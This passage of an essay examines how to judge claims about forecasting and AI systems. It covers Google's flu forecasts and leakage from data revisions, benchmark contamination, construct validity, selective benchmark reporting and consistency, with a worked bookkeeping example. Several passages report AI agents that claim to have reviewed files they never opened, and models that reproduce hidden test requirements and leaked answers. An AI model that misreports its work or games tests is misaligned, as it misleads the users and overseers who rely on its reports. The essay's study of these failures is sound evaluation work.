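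Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, reanalysed that result with data the team had shared. Hospitals often report late or correct their figures. Suppose a state first reports 60 admissions for a week and later changes that to 120. A team forecasting live has only the 60 and forecasts too low. A program tested a year later is given the 120, which is an unfair advantage even though its data excludes the weeks it must predict. ERA had used the corrected figures, while the CDC's ensemble had used those available at the time.

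Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the most recent figure later changed. In the last column, a number below 1 means Google did better than the ensemble.

| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

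Google and the ensemble were equally accurate where the figures had hardly changed. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, produced 20% of Google's total advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the 11%. That may be slightly too strong, because weeks with large corrections may also be harder to forecast for other reasons, and Google kept a small lead where corrections were modest. Still, it is hard to explain without leakage why Google had no advantage in the first row.

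The forecasting scientist had warned of this in the September 2025 commentary, having seen models that looked strong on past data fail in real time, partly because of late corrections. The scientist wanted a live test before calling the work a breakthrough. Google began such a test in November, when it started submitting weekly flu forecasts for every state, according to Google Research. Bracher and Funk find the live results convincing. They see no contradiction with their own finding, because the team had substantially changed its method and because models' relative performance can vary a lot over time. They also point out that matching the CDC's ensemble, as the earlier system probably did, was already impressive.

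### The two Google flu projects compared

| | Google Flu Trends | The 2025–26 model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, this week | Hospital admissions with confirmed flu, up to four weeks ahead |
| Inputs | Google searches | Past hospital admissions, in the earlier Covid version |
| Baseline | None reported at launch | Last week's admissions, plus the CDC's ensemble and rival models |
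| Updating | Ignored new official data until its last season | New forecasts each week as official data arrive |
| Openness | Search terms secret | Forecasts public; best Covid programs released, but not the whole system |
| Scorekeeper | Google, then outside researchers | CDC |

The change in inputs probably matters most. Unlike an estimate based on searches, a forecast based on past admissions uses the same kind of data that it predicts. It can still go wrong if hospitals change how they test or report, but anyone can then see the error by comparing the forecast with the next week's data.

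Search data remains useful alongside official data. In *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends*, Kandula, Pei and Shaman combined search data with a mathematical model of how flu spreads. In *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (2026), Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues use it with conventional surveillance to predict when outbreaks will begin.

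Independent scoring is the other large difference. Every FluSight team submits its forecasts before the outcome is known, and the CDC scores them all by the same rule. Google can't drop a bad week or choose a more flattering measure afterwards. It could still have declined to publicise a poor result, and its two entries gave it two chances of a high rank, but these selection effects are very small compared with that of choosing from 50 million queries.

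The two projects' accuracy figures can't be compared directly, because Google Flu Trends estimated a percentage of doctor visits and the new model forecasts a count of hospital admissions. There is stronger evidence that the new model works, because its test was much harder to pass by chance.

### What one winning season leaves open

FluSight's 2025–26 season included forecasts for more than 1,300 combinations of place and week, but all were for the same epidemic. States tend to peak at about the same time, so a model that guesses the national trend correctly will do well in many of them at once. Finishing first among 39 models probably took some luck as well as skill. Rankings have varied from season to season, so Google's model could remain very good and still not finish first again.

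The current season will be a different kind of test because flu arrived early. Last year, flu admissions began to rise in mid-November. This year, the rate of medical visits for flu had already passed 140 per 100,000 patients in the week of September 13, about seven weeks earlier than in the previous two seasons, according to Epic Research's *Influenza Season Is Here Early This Year* (2026). Rivers (2026) reports in *Outbreak Outlook* that 11.3% of flu tests were positive by mid-November, compared with less than 2% a year before. A program that relies heavily on the calendar could do badly this season, while one that follows recent admissions should adapt.

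A pandemic would be much harder to forecast. ERA chooses programs by how well they predict past data, and a new virus has none. Martinson and colleagues offer some evidence that their system can cope with scarce data, because it did well on RSV, which had few past figures. But RSV comes back every winter and most people have had it before. A new flu virus could spread in summer, affect different age groups and lead people or governments to change their behaviour within days. Covid became harder to predict whenever new variants and policies appeared, according to BioTechniques' *AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk*. Google Flu Trends had also done well in an ordinary winter before it missed the 2009 pandemic.

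The new model would at least receive hospital figures every week, so it could start correcting itself far sooner than the 2008 model did, but no one knows how many weeks that would take. Early in a pandemic, when cases grow fast, even a delay of two or three weeks could leave its forecasts several times too low.

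## Which warning signs carry over to current AI systems

Google's new flu model had an independent evaluator and a simple baseline to beat, while Google Flu Trends had neither when it launched. Readers can spot such differences before anyone knows how well a system will work in use. The table shows which of eight warning signs apply to each of eleven claims. An unstable instrument is a model or data source that can change without notice. The last column covers people changing their behavior in response to a system's output or score. A question mark means the public record isn't enough to tell whether a sign applies.

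| Claim | Outcome | No live test | No cheap baseline | Unreported attempts | Possible leakage | Metric unlike the use | No outside access | Unstable instrument | People react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends, 2008 | Failed | partly | yes | no | partly | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Epic sepsis model, first version | Fell short | ? | ? | ? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
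| Zillow Offers | Failed | partly | ? | ? | no | yes | partly | no | yes |
| SWE-bench Verified scores, early 2025 | AI slowed sixteen experts down | yes | yes | ? | yes | yes | no | no | partly |
| Llama 4 Maverick on Arena | Released version ranked 32nd | no | no | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Medical exam scores, 2024 | Users did no better than with a web search | yes | yes | ? | yes | yes | no | partly | no |
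| "Superhuman" forecasting bot, 2024 | Evidence collapsed | yes | no | ? | yes | partly | no | partly | no |
| Google's Covid forecasts on old data | Lead came from leakage | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | partly | no |
| Epic sepsis model, second version | Held up | ? | ? | ? | partly | partly | yes | no | yes |
| AI forecasters, 2026 | Held up | no | no | partly | no | partly | no | partly | no |
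| Google's flu forecasts, 2025–26 | Held up | no | no | partly | no | no | no | partly | no |

In six of the eight claims that failed or fell short, the score did not measure what users needed, and five had a clear risk of leakage. Eight of the eleven question marks are for Epic and Zillow, which published little, so a lack of outside access can also hide the other warning signs.

The successful cases also had warning signs. Epic's second model was still hard for outsiders to inspect, and its alerts could prompt the orders that made a patient count as septic. Google's flu programs were found by searching through many candidates, and the best AI forecasters were the top few of several hundred entries. In each case, other people then collected better evidence, and the claim held up.

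Most of these cases became well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how much a sign raises the risk of failure. That also depends on how common the sign is among sound claims:

P(fails | sign) = f·a / (f·a + (1 − f)·b)

Here f is the share of all claims that fail, a is the share of failed claims with the sign, and b is the share of sound claims with it. Suppose 20% of claims fail. A sign that appears in 90% of failed claims and 80% of sound ones raises the chance that a claim fails to only 22%. A sign that appears in 60% of failed claims and 10% of sound ones raises it to 60%. For today's models, the lack of a live test is probably closer to the first sign. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) report in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that most popular benchmarks use a fixed, public set of questions, so good and bad models alike launch without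 a live test.

### Scores on fresh questions

Researchers have often checked for overfitting by writing new questions for an old test. The ImageNet check, in which scores fell but the ranking held, also separated overfitting from other causes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the gap between a model's error on the old test and its error on the new one into three parts:

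L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are all the pictures that the old and new collection procedures could have produced. The first part is overfitting to the old test, the second is the difference in difficulty between D and D′, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new pictures, chance could account for only about one percentage point.

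To tell overfitting from difficulty, Recht and colleagues compared many models and found that, in percentages,

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 80% on the old pictures gets about 69% on the new ones, and a model that scores 70% gets about 58%. The better models lost slightly less, which is evidence against overfitting. Scores also returned nearly to their original level when the researchers used only the easiest new pictures. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the loss to a statistical bias in how the original team had matched the two sets. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 of the 11.7 lost points unexplained. Small differences in how people select pictures can therefore lower scores by as many points as the field had gained in about five years.

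Language models have more opportunity to memorize a test because they train on much of the internet. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The new set, GSM1k, closely matched the original. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and people given 15 minutes solved slightly more new problems than old ones.

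Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models hardly dropped. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% and still solved more than half of them. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues lean towards the explanation that a strong enough model learns the arithmetic even if it has seen the test.

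*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the scores of 47 public models on original and reworded questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and none of the models moved more than three places. Contamination doesn't change a ranking if it helps all the models about equally. The method can detect cheating, since a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on the GSM8K answers fell 17 places on the reworded questions. But the 47 models were older ones that anyone could download, such as Llama 3, and developers' habits may have changed since.

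*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, suggests that overfitting carries over to current AI systems. The paper reports two current coding models' scores on 89 familiar tasks and on altered versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, which narrowed Kimi's lead from 8 points to 5.5. The alterations may have made the tasks harder, so overfitting may explain only part of the drop.

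The evidence against Kimi is more direct. One task was to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions gave no vocal ranges. When researchers had the model list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests checked. A musician might guess standard ranges, but the model produced what appeared to be hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are approximate.

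ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, went further. After solving one problem from the coding test HumanEval, it wrote out the next four problems and their official solutions, including a typing error. The researchers recalculated its scores on 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked questions. Its average dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. The corrected score understates the model's ability, because it could surely have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But two of its rivals lost less than two points, so the leak in Baidu's model strongly affected the original ranking.

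Harder new tests can separate models that an older test had bunched together. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores for six models on the company's old and new coding tests. The gap between the best and worst models was 7.6 points on the old test and 21.6 on the new one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stayed first and second, while SWE-2 dropped from third to last. VentureBeat reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero on another new test after getting 39% on SWE-Bench Pro. These results show that a middling score on one coding test is a poor guide to the next, though a low score on a harder test doesn't prove that a model had memorized the easier one.

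Leakage of test answers into training data is a serious warning sign for any score on a public test, including the scores of leading models. OpenAI found that three leading models had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified. Leakage matters less for rankings, unless one developer's model was trained on far more of the answers than the others.

### What the scores stand for

A model can do well on fresh questions that measure the wrong thing. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) raised the problem of construct validity for machine learning and quoted two researchers who knew of no simple test for it. Four years later, *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that 53.4% of them came with evidence of construct validity and 16.0% with error margins or statistical tests for comparing models. Some of the reviewers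 write in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that about half of the benchmark papers never clearly defined what they were measuring.

Poor validity can also make a model look worse than it is. If a test requires answers in a particular data format, a model that gets the format wrong will seem to lack the skill being tested. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) mentions a benchmark that marked "5 dollars" wrong because the official answer was "$5". After researchers corrected such faults in one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place.

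Developers then choose which of these tests to advertise. Baack and colleagues collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, but developers presented it as a coding test in only 53.7% of the releases that used it. Some listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

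Developers can therefore also leave attempts unreported by choosing which benchmarks to show. If two equally good models take 20 tests, each will lead on about ten by luck, and each developer can publish only those ten. Baack and colleagues recorded only what developers showed, so they can't say how often this happens, and some tests appear in only one developer's announcements because they are new or specialised. But criticism seems to have little effect on which tests developers choose. In July 2025, reviewers reported that 29% of the chemistry and biology questions they had checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the announcements that cited the test came out after that report.

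Launch charts for AI models also tend to lack a needed baseline. They usually compare a model with its rivals, which helps someone choose between them. Launch charts seldom include what someone deciding whether to use AI at all needs to know, which is how well people do without it or with a much cheaper model.

### Right once and right every time

An average score also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same few questions every time or on different ones each time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.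 Within every group of variants, they succeeded at least once in four tries, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

Long tasks multiply this problem. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, a task of n steps succeeds with probability

pⁿ

If an agent has a 97% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it has a 54% chance of getting 20 steps in a row right. Real agents can do better by noticing and correcting their mistakes, or worse if an early mistake makes the later steps fail.

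The exam doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to people. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who works only with text should expect fewer errors.

*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that matters more at work. The study tested 12 agents on reviewing collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user, so roughly half of all the reports concealed a gap. Agents missed almost twice as many planted defects in the runs with concealed gaps as in runs where they looked at every file.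 A benchmark that grades only the final answer would miss the false report whenever the answer happened to be right.

### Models that change behind one name

Google could change its search engine without telling the people who relied on Flu Trends. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can likewise change the model, its hidden instructions, its tools or how long it reasons, and still offer the chatbot under the same name. Results from a test in March may therefore not apply to the system in use in June.

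There is little public evidence about how often unannounced updates make models worse. *GardenBench* (2026) offers a lightweight daily test that could help reveal such updates. A company can also keep a private set of questions and ask them again every few months. By the earlier formula for medical trials, it would need about 680 answers each time for an 80% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. Asking the same questions each time reduces that number, because their difficulty doesn't vary. Users of a downloaded model avoid the problem, since their copy changes only when they replace it.

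Even without secret updates, one model name can cover several systems. The leaderboard Zhu studied listed 548 configurations, and the same model could appear several times with different reasoning settings. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that developers publish coding scores but say very little about the prompts, tools and number of attempts they used. Two scores on the same test may therefore not be comparable.

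Outsiders are still better off than they were with Epic's sepsis model, because anyone can pay to test a released chatbot. But they can't inspect its training data, so researchers look for evidence of leakage in typing errors the model has copied from test questions. Developers also react to public tests far more than flu patients reacted to Google's website, because once a score helps to sell a model, its developer has a reason to train for the test.

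### Where the comparison breaks down

Google Flu Trends used one formula to estimate one number. When it overestimated flu in one winter, there was good reason to expect it to do so again the next, because nothing in the formula would correct the error. A current model does thousands of tasks, and its developer replaces it within months. A 2024 model's failure at counting coffee mugs is therefore weak evidence about its skill at contract law or about the abilities of its 2026 successor.

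Flaws in a test last longer than flaws in the models it measures. Benchmark answers that are on the internet can leak into the next model's training data too, and a metric that leaves out the time people spend checking a model's output will still leave it out as models improve. The warning signs are therefore more useful for judging evidence than for predicting what AI will be unable to do.

Some results need hardly any of these checks. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. A computer checked every step of the reasoning, a process called formal verification. The answer could not have leaked because none existed, and a proof is correct regardless of how many attempts failed. The baseline was the work of all the experts who had not found a proof. People must still confirm that the formal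 statement matches the announcement, but that is far easier than finding the proof.

Such a proof shows that AI can contribute to original research at the highest level, but not how often a system succeeds. Suppose a system finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, and a checker rejects every wrong one. After 300 attempts it has a 95% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. Without the checker, its user would have about three correct proofs among the 300 and no quick way to find them. Kelly and colleagues point out the same contrast between machine-checked mathematics and mistakes on simple tasks. A good checker can make an unreliable system very productive. Most office work has no such checker, and software tests are only a partial one, since some patches passed SWE-bench but failed human review.

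### Stable worlds and general ability

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who worked with Katsikopoulos on the one-number flu rule, concludes from Google's failure that complex algorithms do well in stable conditions, where the future resembles the past, and that simple rules often do as well or better elsewhere. The team's *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* explains the difference by comparing two kinds of test data. A random held-out sample comes from the same source as the training data, but data from a later year or another place can contain something entirely new, such as swine flu.

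The *Reply* mocks the bank Goldman Sachs, which ran a million simulations of the 2018 football World Cup and predicted that Brazil would beat Germany in the final. France beat Croatia. That is weak evidence, since even an excellent forecaster will usually fail to name the winner of a large tournament. The flu results are better evidence. The team improved its rule by adding part of the latest trend:

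estimate = last week + 0.44 · (last week − the week before)

If flu rises from 3% to 4% of doctor visits, this rule estimates 4.44% for the next week. Its average error was 0.17 percentage points, slightly below the 0.20 of the original rule, which had already beaten Google Flu Trends. The team wants researchers to work out which kind of method suits which situation, and doesn't think that simple rules always perform best.

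Later results have gone against the strong version of the argument. Politics and epidemics are unstable, yet by 2026 complex AI systems forecast elections as well as top humans and hospital admissions better than the other contestants. These systems read the news or receive new hospital figures before every forecast, which supports Castle's reply that adapting matters more than simplicity. The practical advice has held up much better. Most models in the flu contest couldn't consistently beat the previous week's figure, and no system on ForecastBench reliably beat the market price it could see. A fixed benchmark is about as stable as a world can be, so Gigerenzer's distinction is a good reason to doubt that a score will carry over unchanged to a workplace where the tasks keep changing.

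Researchers on the other side think that benchmarks, for all their faults, measure something real, because scores on very different tests rise and fall together. Zhu examined 96 configurations scored on the same twelve tests, ranging from science questions to paid office tasks. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single common factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests shared. If high scores came mainly from leaked answers to particular tests, there would be no reason to expect a model that did well on one to do well on the other eleven.

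Part of this agreement arises because newer models do better on everything. When Zhu removed the trend over time, the common factor's share fell by 14.9 points to about 60%. Zhu doesn't treat the trend as an error, since newer models really have improved. A bigger limitation is that all twelve columns are test scores, which Zhu did not compare with results at work. A correlation of 0.79 also means that one test accounts for only about 62% of the variation in another, so a buyer can't safely replace a test of the relevant task with a general ranking.

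This second view has much stronger evidence when the claim is that this year's models are more capable than last year's. Freiesleben and Zezulka also accept that benchmark results can support conclusions about research progress, given some extra assumptions. Results from studies of people at work have improved along with the scores. AI slowed expert programmers down in early 2025, and studies a year later found probable gains. But a high average or rank doesn't show that a model can do a particular job with an acceptable number of errors.

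### A 90% score, sign by sign

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 90% on a public benchmark of 500 bookkeeping tasks, two percentage points above its closest rival. The company also says the model can take over a bookkeeper's routine work. The announcement includes a bar chart but no description of the test conditions.

The lead is the easiest part to check. With 500 tasks, a score of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 points if the errors are independent, so the lead could easily be luck. If the company also tested five equally good versions and published the best score, that selection alone would have raised the published score by about 1.6 points on average.

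The tasks are public, so they may have been in the model's training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail that covers leakage checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset. The company could alter the tasks slightly and report the new score. If its model lost 13 to 16 points, as the two coding models did, the score would be about 75%.

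Whether 75% or 90% is good depends on the baseline. Ordinary accounting software might already handle 70% of the tasks without any AI, and the chart doesn't say. The metric is also unlike the use, because an employer cares about the time and the mistakes that remain. If a bookkeeper checks every result, finds every error and redoes those tasks by hand, the average time per task is

c + (1 − p) · t

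where c is the time to check a result, p is the model's success rate, and t is the time to do the task by hand. Let t be 30 minutes.

| Time to check | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| 25 minutes | 28 minutes | 32.5 minutes |

Even a 75% success rate saves more than half the time if checking is quick, but if checking is slow, the advertised 90% saves two minutes and 75% makes the bookkeeper slower. The checking time matters more than the disputed 15 points, and the announcement doesn't mention it. Bookkeepers may also check less carefully after a run of correct results, which would let some errors reach the accounts.

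On this evidence, the model is probably one of the better ones at bookkeeping questions, and its success rate on new tasks is probably below 90%. The claim about taking over routine work has no support yet. An employer could test it by asking the company for a fixed version of the model, taking the next 200 real tasks as they arrive, and tossing a coin to decide which ones the bookkeeper does with the model. Someone who doesn't know which tasks were done with the model would then check the work for errors. If task times typically vary by 15 minutes, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 minutes, so the test could detect a saving of 17 minutes per task but not a saving of 2.
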